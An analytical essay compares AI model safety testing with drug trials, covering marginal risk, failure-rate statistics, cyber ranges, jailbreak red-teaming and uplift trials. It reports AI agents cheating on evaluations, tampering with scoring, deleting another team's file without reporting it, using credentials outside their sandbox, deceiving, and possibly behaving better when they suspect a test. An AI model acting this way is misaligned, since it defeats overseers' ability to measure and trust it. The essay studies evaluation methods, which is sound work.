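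The argument is weaker for harms that no user intends, as Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge in the case of accidents. If a model tended to delete records of its own mistakes, every product built on it would inherit that tendency, though the damage would depend on which records the model could reach. Similarly, a model that cannot find flaws in software, even with good tools and further training, cannot help an attacker find them in any setting. Testing a model can therefore show whether it has a tendency or ability necessary for a harm, but not how much harm will follow. *AI safety is sometimes a model property*, a reply to the essay, similarly argues that some safety measures belong in the model and others in the system around it. Narayanan and Kapoor also consider tests in which people attack a model useful as an early warning of what criminals will soon be able to do. They want outside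 parties to lead these tests, because a developer has reasons not to find out how much harm its model could help cause.

A drug's safety, like an AI model's, depends on how people use it. The same opioid tablet is more dangerous in a teenager's pocket than in a cancer ward. The FDA can treat safety almost as a property of the tablet because the label, the doctor and the pharmacist control most of the circumstances in which people take it. Anthropic also controlled some of the circumstances of use when it released Mythos only to a handful of companies. Evidence about how those companies used the model would have been informative about that release, but much less informative about a release to everyone.

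### The comparator

The blood pressure trial compares the drug with a placebo. For a model, the usual proposal is to measure marginal risk, which Narayanan and Kapoor define as the additional risk of releasing the model compared with existing models and non-AI technologies. Suppose that 20 in every 1,000 would-be fraudsters succeed with a search engine and ordinary software, and 26 in 1,000 succeed with the new model. The marginal risk is then 6 in 1,000, because 20 would have succeeded without the model.

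Narayanan, Kapoor and a large group of co-authors had applied this framework to open-weight models. They judged the marginal risk to be low for finding software vulnerabilities automatically and substantial for producing intimate images of people without their consent. Such judgements can go out of date quickly. Two years after the essay, Mythos was finding decades-old flaws in widely used software.

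The choice of comparator can also hide a risk. ICH's *Population Exposure* (1995), a guideline agreed on by regulators in Europe, Japan and the United States, says that a trial against another active drug does not directly measure how often the harm occurs without treatment. This is why Merck could dispute how to interpret the VIGOR trial, which compared rofecoxib with naproxen. Comparing a new model with last year's model has the same weakness. If a rule allows each model to be 10% riskier than the one before, ten models in a row can pass, and the tenth will be about 2.6 times as risky as the model they started from. A comparison with no AI would avoid this, but it becomes more hypothetical every year because both attackers and defenders already use AI.

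Loss of control is simpler in one respect, because its background rate without advanced AI is zero. A single confirmed case would therefore be strong evidence, much as four babies with phocomelia were. But relying on such evidence means waiting for a first case, which might be a catastrophe.

### Outcomes without probabilities, and outcomes nobody has listed

To decide whether the tablet's benefits outweigh its harms, a regulator can in principle list the possible harms, multiply the probability of each by its severity, and add up the results:

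expected harm = p₁h₁ + p₂h₂ + p₃h₃ + …

Fainting might be common and mild, and liver failure rare and terrible, but the trial and earlier experience give some basis for every number.

Knightian uncertainty, which the economist Frank Knight described in 1921, is a situation in which people can list the possible events but cannot assign probabilities to them. In the formula, the regulator knows the h's, at least roughly, but has no sound way to estimate the p's. For example, anyone can list "the model helps a small group to release a pathogen" as a risk, but there is no series of similar cases from which to work out how often it happens. Carpenter and Ezell say it is not known whether regulators can assign probabilities to the various risks of AI well enough to base decisions on them.

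They also make a stronger claim, using a term from the economists John Kay and Mervyn King. Under radical uncertainty, some of the outcomes are not on the list because nobody has imagined them. The sum then has terms missing, and the regulator cannot tell whether they are small. Carpenter's earlier paper connects this to the axioms of probability. The probability that at least one of several separate events will happen is the sum of their individual probabilities, but one can only add up events that somebody has already distinguished from one another. He also uses a simple model from insurance, in which the total loss over a period is

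X = Y₁ + Y₂ + … + Y_N

where N is the number of events and each Y is the cost of one of them. Insurers can estimate both for hurricanes. One of Carpenter's examples for AI is a system that takes over the electricity grid, and for that there is no record of either.

Banking provides an example of a missing term. Before 2008, American supervisors ran stress tests to calculate how financial institutions would cope with bad conditions, but they did not test a severe enough fall in house prices. Carpenter and Ezell expect hired testers who attack AI models to be biased in the same way, towards scenarios people have already thought of. They do not conclude that regulators should act on the worst story anyone can invent, and a sensible analysis of such a story would also include what people would do to stop it.

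Critics of Knight often object that people can always state a probability if someone makes them bet. They can, and AI researchers often do, but the number is only as reliable as the evidence for it. Radical uncertainty applies to every new technology, as it did to DES, so it cannot by itself justify treating AI differently from drugs. That also requires the premise that the outcomes nobody has foreseen could be much worse for AI than for a product that acts on the body.

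### The sample size

Suppose the company does have a fixed product, a realistic set of uses and a failure that everyone can recognise. It runs n tests and sees no failures. How high could the true failure rate still be?

If each test fails with probability p, independently of the others, then the chance that all n succeed is (1 − p)ⁿ. Statisticians look for the value of p at which a clean result would be just barely surprising, by convention a chance of 5%:

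(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives

n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3.0

When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so

p ≈ 3/n

This is the rule of three. If the true rate were higher than 3/n, fewer than one in twenty such series of tests would record no events. The rule has been in the medical literature since at least 1975, according to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, and drug regulators use it routinely.

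The ICH guideline covers drugs that people take for a long time for conditions that do not threaten their lives, such as the blood pressure tablet. It recommends that about 1,500 people take the drug before approval, including 300 to 600 for six months and 100 for a year. If none of the 1,500 has a particular reaction, the rule puts the upper limit on its rate at 3/1,500, or 1 in 500. For the 100 people who took the drug for a year, the limit is 3%, which is also the guideline's figure. ICH says that trials before approval are not expected to characterise reactions that affect fewer than 1 in 1,000 patients. The FDA tells companies that no trial programme can be large enough to detect every safety problem.

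Hy's Law lets the FDA estimate the risk of severe liver injury from a smaller trial. If no Hy's Law cases appear among 3,000 closely observed people, the true rate of such cases is probably no more than 1 in 1,000. About a tenth of these cases become severe, so the FDA puts the upper limit for severe injury at 1 in 10,000. Showing that directly would take 30,000 people.

AI companies can run far more tests than this, because each test may take seconds. But people also use models far more often than they take any drug. Jones and colleagues wrote in 2025 that models in public use already processed billions of queries a day.

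| Evidence, with no events | Upper limit on the rate | Events this still allows |
|---|---|---|
| 1,500 patients | 1 in 500 | 2,000 among a million patients |
| 3,000 patients | 1 in 1,000 | 1,000 among a million patients |
| 1 million tests of a model | 3 in a million | 3,000 a day at a billion uses a day |
| 3 billion tests of a model | 1 in a billion | 1 a day at a billion uses a day |

A model that passes a million tests without a failure could still fail up to 3,000 times a day if it is used a billion times a day, though the true number could be zero. Whether 3,000 failures would be acceptable depends on their type, since people would hardly notice 3,000 wrong sums, but 3,000 successful attacks on hospitals would be a disaster. To rule out more than one failure in ten years of such use, the company would need about 11 trillion tests without a failure.

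### When the limit does not hold

The calculation depends on the tests being a random sample of real use. Suppose that 0.1% of real use consists of long jobs in which the model works alone, and that the model fails in 1% of them. If the million tests include no such jobs, the model may pass them all, yet fail 10,000 times a day in real use, more than three times the calculated maximum. The tests would also misrepresent real use if the model recognised them and behaved better in them.

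OpenAI has tried to narrow the gap by testing new models on conversations like those people have with its existing ones. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026) drew on about 1.3 million conversations from four releases in the GPT-5 series between August 2025 and March 2026. These conversations are much closer to a random sample of real use than a set of questions written by a tester, but they exclude business accounts, OpenAI's coding tool Codex and the interface through which other firms build the models into their own products. For one of the four releases, GPT-5.4, the researchers made their predictions without knowing the outcome.

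Attackers search for inputs that make a model fail. Suppose one prompt in a trillion makes the model drop all its restrictions. A million random tests would have a one-in-a-million chance of finding it, and ordinary users, at a billion uses a day, would come across it about once every three years. But an attacker who searches systematically may find it in a week, use it successfully every time and post it online. The average failure rate over random inputs is then almost irrelevant. Drug makers have also faced people who deliberately defeat safeguards, such as those who crushed OxyContin tablets to get round their slow release, but most patients don't try to harm anyone with their medicine.

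The other weak point is the assumption that failures are independent. The FDA describes most severe liver injury from drugs as idiosyncratic, meaning that it depends on something about the individual patient, so patients' livers tend to fail separately. Copies of a model are identical, so whatever makes one fail may make all of them fail. A flaw might appear only on certain dates, or only after a particular event in the news, and a million tests run in one week would cover only that week's conditions. If the flaw did appear, the failures would all come on the same day, which could be much worse for a banking system or a power grid than the same number spread over ten years.

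Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini found a similar limit for conventional software in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (1993). Aircraft builders were aiming for less than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours of flight, but a single computer would need more than 100,000 years to complete that many hours of testing. On Littlewood and Strigini's assumptions, if one knows nothing else about a piece of software that has run for a time t without failing, its probability of running for a further time s without failing is t/(t + s). It therefore has only an even chance of getting through another period as long as the first. By the same formula, counting uses instead of hours, an AI model that has passed a million tests without failing has about a one in 1,000 chance of getting through its first billion uses without a failure.

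They concluded that testing could support only much more modest claims, and that other evidence, such as a simple design or a mathematical proof, could add only limited support. Such evidence is harder to get for frontier models than for flight software. The models' designs are not simple enough to provide it, because training sets the weights and no engineer can read off what each one does. Flight software also comes with a specification of what the aircraft should do, so engineers can generally agree on whether the software has failed.

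### Getting more out of each test

Researchers have looked for ways to estimate rare failures without running billions of tests. The method of Jones and colleagues relies on the fact that a test contains more information than pass or fail. For each query, they measure the probability that the model's answer will show the unwanted behaviour, which they call the elicitation probability. It is tiny for most queries, and much of the risk comes from the few for which it is highest. They found that the worst cases get worse in a regular way as the number of queries grows. If p is the elicitation probability of the worst query that one should expect among n, then for large n

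−log(−log p) ≈ c + d × log n

They fit the constants c and d to the ten most dangerous queries in a small test, then extend the line to a larger number of queries. When they used 900 queries to predict the worst case among 90,000, 86% of their forecasts about misuse were within a factor of ten of the truth. Underestimating the worst case is the dangerous kind of error, and across their main misuse tests the method did so 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler statistical method.

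They extrapolated by a factor of at most about a thousand, but going from 1,000 tests to a billion uses requires a factor of a million. They think the line would continue that far, but checking would take too many queries. They also drew the small and large sets of queries from the same source, and their simulated attackers did not adapt to the model's answers.

*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) describes another method. Researchers alter a model's internal activity to create a less safe version that gives harmful answers more often, then correct for the alteration to estimate how often the original model would give such answers to the same query. With 500 samples, they can estimate probabilities of around 1 in 10,000. With ordinary sampling, 500 answers would probably include no harmful ones, and the rule of three would then give an upper bound of 6 in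 1,000.

*Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) estimates the probability of a rare event by breaking it into a series of less rare ones. The researchers find the prompts that produce the most extreme responses, search among similar prompts for more extreme ones, and repeat. If one prompt in ten passes each stage, three stages correspond to a probability of 1 in 1,000. They needed as few as 200 tests per estimate. The behaviours they studied were excessively long and repetitive answers, which waste computing power but are far from catastrophic. Their estimates also depended substantially on how they generated the prompts, and they warn readers not to treat them as rates of failure in real use.

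Like Hy's Law for liver failure, these methods could give a tighter limit on some AI failures from a manageable sample. They work only when researchers can already define the failure and score it in a single response, so they don't help with harms that nobody can define or that happen after the conversation ends.

### How long the drug protocol took to write

Drug testing is a mature science and AI testing is only a few years old, so it would be unfair to compare them directly. Zimmerman published his observation about enzymes and jaundice, now called Hy's Law, in 1978. By then the FDA had been approving or refusing drugs without it for forty years, since Congress first required drug companies to submit evidence of safety. Carpenter estimates that medicine took a century or more to learn the possible harms of most drugs well and attach probabilities to them. Pharmacologists first described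 sudden poisoning, then slow poisoning, in animals and later in patients. Cancer researchers had to separate short-term from long-term toxicity, and agree on what they meant by a cure, before they could run trials in phases.

Carpenter and Ezell therefore say that their list of difficulties should not be read as an "impossibility result". Carpenter also considers basing the protocol on the stress tests that supervisors run on banks. A stress test estimates how one institution would cope with a particular disaster, so it does not need a large sample of identical products. But he says he knows of no financial regulator that requires a stress test before a firm may release a product, so somebody would still have to decide which results should block a model's release.

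For harms that have not happened yet, he suggests what he calls speculative pathology. Experts, possibly with the help of AI, would write detailed accounts of how a system might cause a disaster and how much damage it would do, much as military planners do in war games. These accounts would not show how probable a disaster is, and a vivid scenario could distract from a more likely one. But doctors also had to describe liver failure before anyone could count cases of it, and a regulator could use a good description to decide which smaller events to start recording.

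The company could complete a protocol for a much narrower claim. It could name one version of the model, list the tools that version can use, run it only on the company's own servers and define a type of output that is harmful in any context. If a million conversations drawn at random from real use contained no such output, the company could claim a rate below 3 per million conversations for ordinary users of that version. The claim would not cover attackers, and it would no longer apply once the company changed the model.

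## Laboratory tests of AI models

Developers and government institutes already test frontier models in the laboratory, although no one has written a complete protocol like those used for drugs. Many of these tests are capability evaluations, which measure what a model can do, especially at dangerous tasks. A team can test a model's hacking skills in a few days, whereas a large drug trial takes years. But the tests take place in an artificial setting, so a regulator has to work out what the results imply about harm outside that setting.

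### How testers build and score an evaluation

Testers choose an ability, such as breaking into computers, and turn it into a task with an outcome they can check. In *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, the AI Security Institute (AISI), a research body within the British government, describes how it does this for hacking. The testers hide a "flag", a string of letters and numbers, in a simulated computer system. They give the model a goal and rules about which systems it may attack, and the model has to find the flag, for example by exploiting a security flaw.

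AISI first tested models with adapted public hacking puzzles. These were too simple and unrealistic for advanced models and gave little information about how defenders monitor a network, according to *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI* (Ghanem, 2025). The institute therefore began to build cyber ranges, which are simulated networks of many machines. In most of its ranges, AISI arranges the security weaknesses in a chain, so a model has to get through one to reach the next. A range called The Last Ones has 32 steps and would take a person about 20 hours. Testers can record how many steps a model completes as well as whether it finishes.

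A model can also score well without having the ability being tested. AISI counts it as cheating when a model breaks the rules or leaves the scope of the task to take a shortcut, such as searching the internet for the solution. Every model it checked for cheating tried to cheat at least some of the time. To measure how much cheating can inflate scores, the security company Dreadnode audited 1,518 attempts by 22 models at 23 hacking tasks. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) reports that, without any warning against cheating, the models passed 41.5% of the time on average but solved only 26.1% of the tasks honestly. Stern warnings reduced the cheating but did not end it.

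Evaluators need to audit tests for cheating rather than rely on asking the model afterwards. In AISI's experiments, models that had tried to cheat described what they had done as wrong less than half the time. AISI staff therefore read the transcripts behind every capability result the institute publishes. They are not aware of any cheating they missed, but some could have gone unnoticed.

### Red-teaming

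Capability testers often switch off a model's safeguards to find out what it could do for someone who got past them. Red-teamers leave the safeguards on and look for a jailbreak, an input that gets the model to do something its developer trained it to refuse. Red-teamers may be people or other AI models, and they change their approach when an attempt fails.

Jailbreak tests measure a model's defences more than its skill. OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests in its tests of jailbreaks for hacking, compared with 59% for the older GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra is also better at hacking, so it is more capable of harm even though it refused more often. Whether the public is safer depends on how hard attackers try. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, from the security startup Gray Swan, gives a 1.4% chance that a single jailbreak attempt on GPT-6.2 Astra succeeds for requests about chemical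 weapons. If attempts were independent, someone who made 50 of them would have about an even chance of at least one success.

### What a failed attempt means

If a model breaks into a test network without cheating, testers know it has the ability to break into that network. If it fails, it may lack the ability, or the testers may have given it poor instructions, the wrong tools or too little time. Testers use the term "elicitation" for the work of getting a model's best performance.

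The first results from The Last Ones, a 32-step test range, show how much can depend on how a test is run. In April 2026 Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete the range, but it did so in only three of ten attempts and completed 22 steps on average. More computing power might have improved the result, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Security Institute Advocates Security Best Practices After Mythos Test*. If the model's true success rate was 30%, a team that tried five times would have had a one in six chance of seeing no success (0.7⁵ ≈ 0.17), and might have reported that the model could not complete the range.

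The Decoder noted in an article on models with downloadable weights that AISI's ranges cannot show whether a model fails because it lacks hacking skill or because it loses track of a long plan. The difference matters because a model that can hack but plans badly could become dangerous as soon as somebody wrote software to do the planning for it. AISI had not tuned the downloadable models for the tests and said that it might have slightly underestimated them.

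Red-teaming, like capability testing, gives firmer evidence of danger than of safety. A successful jailbreak proves that the safeguards can fail, but an unsuccessful search proves only that these attackers did not find a way in during the time they had. Drug trials have a milder form of this problem. A trial without liver injuries doesn't rule out rare ones, but the rule of three gives an upper limit on their likely rate. No such formula exists for how much more another team might have elicited from an AI model.

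### The heart drugs that improved the surrogate

A test score is a surrogate endpoint. It stands in for the harms the public cares about, such as hospitals losing power or thieves stealing savings, because nobody can wait for those harms to happen before judging a model. In one well-known case in medicine, a surrogate endpoint was badly misleading.

In the 1980s, doctors knew that people who had survived a heart attack were more likely to die suddenly if their hearts often produced extra, early beats. The drugs encainide and flecainide suppressed these beats, and many doctors prescribed them hoping to prevent deaths. The US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute sponsored the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) to test whether the drugs prevented deaths. The researchers first gave patients a drug and admitted to the main trial only those whose extra beats it suppressed. They then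 randomly assigned these patients to the drug or a placebo.

Debra Echt and colleagues published the results in the *New England Journal of Medicine* in 1991. After an average of ten months, 63 of the 755 patients on the drugs had died, compared with 26 of the 743 on placebo. The surrogate, fewer extra heartbeats, had improved in every patient who entered the main trial, yet the drugs more than doubled the risk of death. The extra beats were partly a sign of a damaged heart, so suppressing them did not repair the damage, and the drugs could themselves cause fatal heart rhythms.

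Extra heartbeats really were linked to sudden death, but the assumption that reducing them would also reduce deaths was wrong. AI developers rely on a similar assumption when they train a model until it does better on a safety test. The training may remove a bad tendency, or it may only teach the model to behave well in situations that resemble the test. In the second case, the score would improve while the danger stayed the same or became harder to detect.

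AI testers have no equivalent of the one-in-ten ratio behind Hy's Law, but they have some evidence that minor and serious misbehaviour go together. Anthropic found in August 2026 that models which had learned to cheat in training went on to more serious misconduct, according to InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026). But that study was also done in a laboratory, so it links one surrogate measure to another rather than to harm in real use.

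### A test network with no planted way in

The strongest recent evidence of a dangerous ability comes from a range called Zero Energy, which AISI built to be much harder than The Last Ones. AISI took five months to design, build and secure it with help from the security firm SpecterOps, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design. Zero Energy has stronger defences than the earlier range and no deliberate way in. AISI wanted to find out whether a model could discover and exploit a route by itself (*Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra*, 2026).

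OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra compromised the network in all 12 of its runs, and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that finished. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time, which suggests that the network was not simply easy. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, gives the times and costs:

| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
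| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | none | – | – |

The fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. The models formed hypotheses, ran experiments and built or repaired their own tools, which AISI had not seen in its ranges before. Henry de Zoete, the institute's chief executive, said he had expected the range to last much longer.

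Twelve runs are enough for a useful estimate when they all have the same result. If the true success rate were below 78%, 12 straight successes would occur less than about one time in twenty (0.78¹² ≈ 0.05). That figure applies only to this network under these conditions, and AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) lists several limitations. The testers had disabled the models' cyber safeguards, so a member of the public using GPT-6.2 Astra would not get the same performance. Nobody was defending the network during the attack. A setup error also gave the models more initial access than AISI had intended.

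These limits reduce what the test implies about attacks on real companies, but they don't account for the change since April. Before Mythos Preview, no model had beaten even the small, weakly defended network. The security company Irregular, working with OpenAI, also measured a large jump. Its *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that GPT-6 Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges on real systems, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol.

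AISI said that its results support OpenAI's decision to rate both models "Critical" for hacking, the highest level in the company's safety framework. A model reaches that level if it can either find and exploit previously unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems without human help, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-protected targets when told only the goal. Zero Energy is mostly relevant to the second ability. One simulated network, however well built, provides little evidence about whether a model can find and exploit flaws in "many" real systems.

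### Counting how often agents cheat

Zero Energy measured an ability. Gray Swan's tracker, launched on 1 December 2026, also measures a tendency, namely how often AI agents cheat at ordinary work when nobody has asked them to. An agent is a model that carries out a task by itself with tools such as a web browser or a command line.

*OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Gray Swan puts each model through 25 scenarios in 11 simulated environments and repeats each variant five times. In one scenario, an agent had to free up space in storage shared by several teams. It deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using and did not report the deletion. Gray Swan also counts cases in which an agent tampers with the scoring system or crosses boundaries it should respect.

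GPT-6.2 Astra cheated least, in 0.8% of runs. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5 both cheated in 4.1%, and Google's Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0%. The highest rates were 50.9% for Grok 4.7, from Elon Musk's company SpaceXAI, and 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. Google's two models had very different rates, so a regulator could not judge a model by its maker's reputation.

Differences this large, measured on the same tasks, are useful to a customer choosing between products. The individual rates are harder to interpret because they are averages over 25 scenarios. A model would score 0.8% if it cheated in one run out of five in one scenario and never cheated in the other 24. Users who mostly gave it work like that one scenario would see it cheat about 20% of the time.

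The rate of cheating also depends on the test. In AISI's hacking tests, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to cheat in 12.6% of its 475 runs and Claude Opus 4.7 in 9.1% of its 475, according to The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*. AISI found no clear link between how capable a model is and how often it cheats, and suspects that the details of training matter more.

*A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (Cawley, 2026) suggests in its headline why a deleted file matters: cheating on small things may predict misconduct on large ones. That is plausible, and the Anthropic study of cheating in training supports it. But Gray Swan has not studied these models in use at hospitals or power companies to see whether those that cheat 50% of the time cause more damage there than those that cheat 1% of the time. Until someone does, the tracker will report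 cheating rates with no agreed level that counts as dangerous.

### Tests that run out of difficult tasks

Drug regulators can keep using the same blood tests for decades because livers do not improve. AI testers have to replace their tasks as models master them. The non-profit evaluator METR summarises a model's ability as its time horizon, the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person needs, that the model completes half the time. METR estimates this by fitting a curve. In its simplest form, the probability that a model completes a task that takes a person a time t is

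P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

where h is the time horizon and β describes how quickly success falls off as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the probability is one half.

*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported in November that time horizons on METR's largely software-based tasks were doubling about every 3.6 months. Public models had reached up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers, compared with about an hour in March 2025. A 27-hour horizon does not mean that one can safely leave a model alone for 27 hours, because the horizon is measured at 50% reliability. If β were 1, the same model would reach 80% reliability only on tasks of up to about 7 hours, and 99% only on tasks of up to about 16 minutes. An employer would probably care about the 99% figure, but a criminal who can try again might accept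 50%.

METR's title also describes capabilities as "getting harder to measure", a problem that had been visible for months. In March, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) discussed METR's estimate of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6. The 95% confidence interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours because the model had solved nearly everything in the test. Cotra, who works at METR, added that the test had few very long tasks and that staff had often guessed how long those would take a person. METR responded by adding harder tasks in the November update.

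Time horizons are an uneven unit of measurement. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 models and found that tasks of 2 to 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI. A model therefore needs much less improvement to go from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one than from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

Work without a checkable answer is even harder to test. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. These early results cover only a few tasks, but they suggest that a time horizon measured on software is less informative about work that depends on judgement.

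Ramez Naam, a technology writer, thinks the gap is very large. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares projected horizons with data OpenAI and Google published about their own staff's use of AI. At 80% reliability, the projections were 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 41 times as long as Google's. Naam derived the projections from a different index of ability, so part of the gap may come from the conversion. Still, real work is messier than a test task, and a surrogate measure needs this kind of check against real use.

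### A release that OpenAI stopped

Test results have stopped at least one major release. On 28 September 2026, Reuters relayed a *Wall Street Journal* report that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October. The model fell short of OpenAI's standards in tests of alignment, meaning how well a model's behaviour matches what its developers intend. Besides the problems with permissions and reporting that Saachi Jain described, the *Journal* reported more deception.

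Its predecessor had done well on the same kind of test. OpenAI had described GPT-6 Astra as better than GPT-5.6 Sol at respecting security boundaries and staying within its authorised scope. A regulator who assumed that the next version would behave at least as well would have been wrong, which is a good reason to test each version separately.

Drug companies also abandon products after disappointing trials, often before the FDA makes a decision, but they know the agency will examine the results if they go ahead. OpenAI set the standard, judged the results and made the decision itself. Its decision to give up a planned release of a flagship model shows that such tests can affect a company's behaviour even when no law requires it, but not what a company would do if the result were borderline and a competitor were about to release something better.

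GPT-6.2 Astra came out in mid-November, less than two months after the news about GPT-6.1. A chemist who changed a failed drug would normally have to start new trials. An outsider might worry that OpenAI had only trained the new model to pass the tests that the old one failed. Some evidence against this comes from the startup Gray Swan, which keeps its test items private so that they stay out of training data. GPT-6.2 Astra had the lowest cheating rate of the 20 models Gray Swan tested.

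### Models that suspect they are in a test

A drug molecule acts the same way in a trial as in ordinary use. Patients may feel better because they know they are in a trial, but researchers account for this by not telling them who gets the placebo. An AI model can detect that a task looks artificial. This is called evaluation awareness, and it could lead the model to behave better than it would in real use or to hide an ability.

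Car emissions testing is a closer precedent than drug testing. Volkswagen programmed diesel engines to recognise an official emissions test and run more cleanly during it. The US Environmental Protection Agency announced in 2015 that some of the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides on the road. Engineers had written the test-detection code deliberately, and investigators could find it in the software. Evaluation awareness in an AI model can arise from training without anyone programming it, and no one can yet identify it just by inspecting the model's weights.

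AISI tested a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 and reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that the model considered the possibility of being in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases. A model can consider this possibility without believing it, and may behave no differently even if it does believe it. The result is also hard to interpret without knowing how often the model considers the same possibility during real work. If it did so in 90% of real jobs, its behaviour in tests might still be a fair guide, since it would suspect a test about as often in both settings. If it did so in only 2% of real jobs, it could in principle behave differently for testers and customers.

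Anthropic said that Claude Mythos 5.2 voiced suspicion of being tested more often than other recent Claude models, and that this makes its real-world behaviour harder to predict, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). In one of Anthropic's tests, the model used files or credentials from outside its permitted environment in 3.1% of scenarios, compared with 39% for Mythos 5. Suspicion could explain some of that improvement, but probably not all of it, because Opus 5.5 voiced suspicion less often and had almost the same rate (3.3%).

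Models also sometimes misjudge what testers want. Forkast reports that in one assessment by the evaluator Apollo Research, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to work out the purpose of the test and was completely wrong in about 70% of the samples. This is somewhat reassuring for now, but a regulator would not want to rely on models continuing to guess badly.

Clean test results can put an upper limit on how often a model misbehaves, but this limit is less useful if the model can recognize tests, an ability called evaluation awareness. A million clean results would then limit only how often the model misbehaves when it thinks someone may be testing it, and more of the same tests would not change this. To learn how the model behaves when it does not suspect a test, researchers need tests that resemble real work more closely, such as OpenAI's replays of real conversations, or observations of the model in use.

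### What a regulator could decide from the results

AISI tested GPT-6.2 Astra from 10 to 13 November. At the median cost per run, the 12 runs would have used about $2,000 of computing in total. If a regulator with the FDA's powers had received the Zero Energy results before OpenAI released the model, it could have concluded that the model was able to break into a fairly well-protected network, so the public's safety depended on the safeguards and on who had access. That finding would have justified demanding red-team results, restricting who could use the model first, as Anthropic did with Mythos, or refusing the release until the safeguards improved. The regulator could also have required the same test for every later version.

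AISI's test measured only the model's ability, with no defenders present. AISI could not have calculated from it how many more companies would suffer break-ins, because that also depends on the attackers, their other tools and the companies' defences.

A model's failure to complete the test would be weaker evidence for releasing it than it might seem. The regulator would want to know how much time and computing power the testers used, whether they tried the best available tools, and how far the model got. A model that stops at step 3 of 32 in every attempt leaves a much wider margin of safety than one that stops at step 31. The finding should also expire. AISI spent five months building Zero Energy, and the first two models to beat it did so as soon as the institute tested them. A regulator could therefore spend far more time building good tests than running them.

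A regulator would need its own or independent testers for laboratory tests, because most public data about the safety of AI models come from the developers' own evaluations. In Zero Energy, the models attacked the network without human help, so even these testers could not learn from it how much a model helps a person. An amateur might misunderstand a model's correct advice, and an expert might get past the step where the model always fails.

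## Randomised trials with people

To learn how much a model helps people, researchers have to compare people who use it with people who don't, and this comparison is easy to get wrong. If students who use a chatbot do better in chemistry than other students, the chatbot may have helped them, or the keenest students may have been the first to try it.

Random assignment is the best way to tell these explanations apart, so drug regulators give it great weight. It tends to balance the groups even on things nobody thought to measure, and it lets statisticians calculate how often chance alone would produce a difference as large as the one observed. Without it, doctors might never have noticed the harm in the CAST heart trial, because the patients all had damaged hearts and deaths among them would not have seemed unusual.

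An uplift trial applies this design to AI. Uplift is how much better a person performs a task with a model than with the tools already available. Researchers randomly choose who gets the model, give everyone else ordinary tools such as web search, and count how many people in each group complete the task. The difference directly measures marginal risk, at least for that task.

Some protections of a drug trial are harder to reproduce in a chatbot trial. Participants know whether they have a chatbot, so a placebo can't hide which group they are in. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting such tests, warns that people in the control group may be able to use commercial AI tools at home, whereas patients on a placebo can rarely get an experimental drug.

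### A trial with 153 novices

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest uplift trial in a physical biology laboratory at the time the paper appeared, in February 2026. The trial tested whether AI would help beginners with the kind of work needed to make a virus from its genetic sequence. The 153 participants, mostly undergraduates, had little or no laboratory experience. They worked alone for eight weeks, in 39 sessions of four hours.

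Researchers randomly assigned 76 participants to use the internet without AI and 77 to use the internet plus the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The models' safety filters were off. Firewalls blocked AI tools for the internet group, and the people who judged the results did not know which group a sample came from. The main endpoint was completing all three core tasks, which were cell culture, molecular cloning and virus production. The researchers counted the 25 people who dropped out or missed too many sessions as not having completed all three tasks.

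Hardly anyone did, in either group:

| Share completing all three core tasks | Internet only | Internet and AI |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers' assumption when planning the trial | 18.8% | 40.4% |
| Forecast by experts and skilled forecasters | 12.0% | 27.0% |
| Result | 6.6% (5 of 76) | 5.2% (4 of 77) |

If AI made no difference, the AI group would do at least this well about three times in four (P = 0.759). By convention, researchers call a result significant only if that probability is below 0.05.

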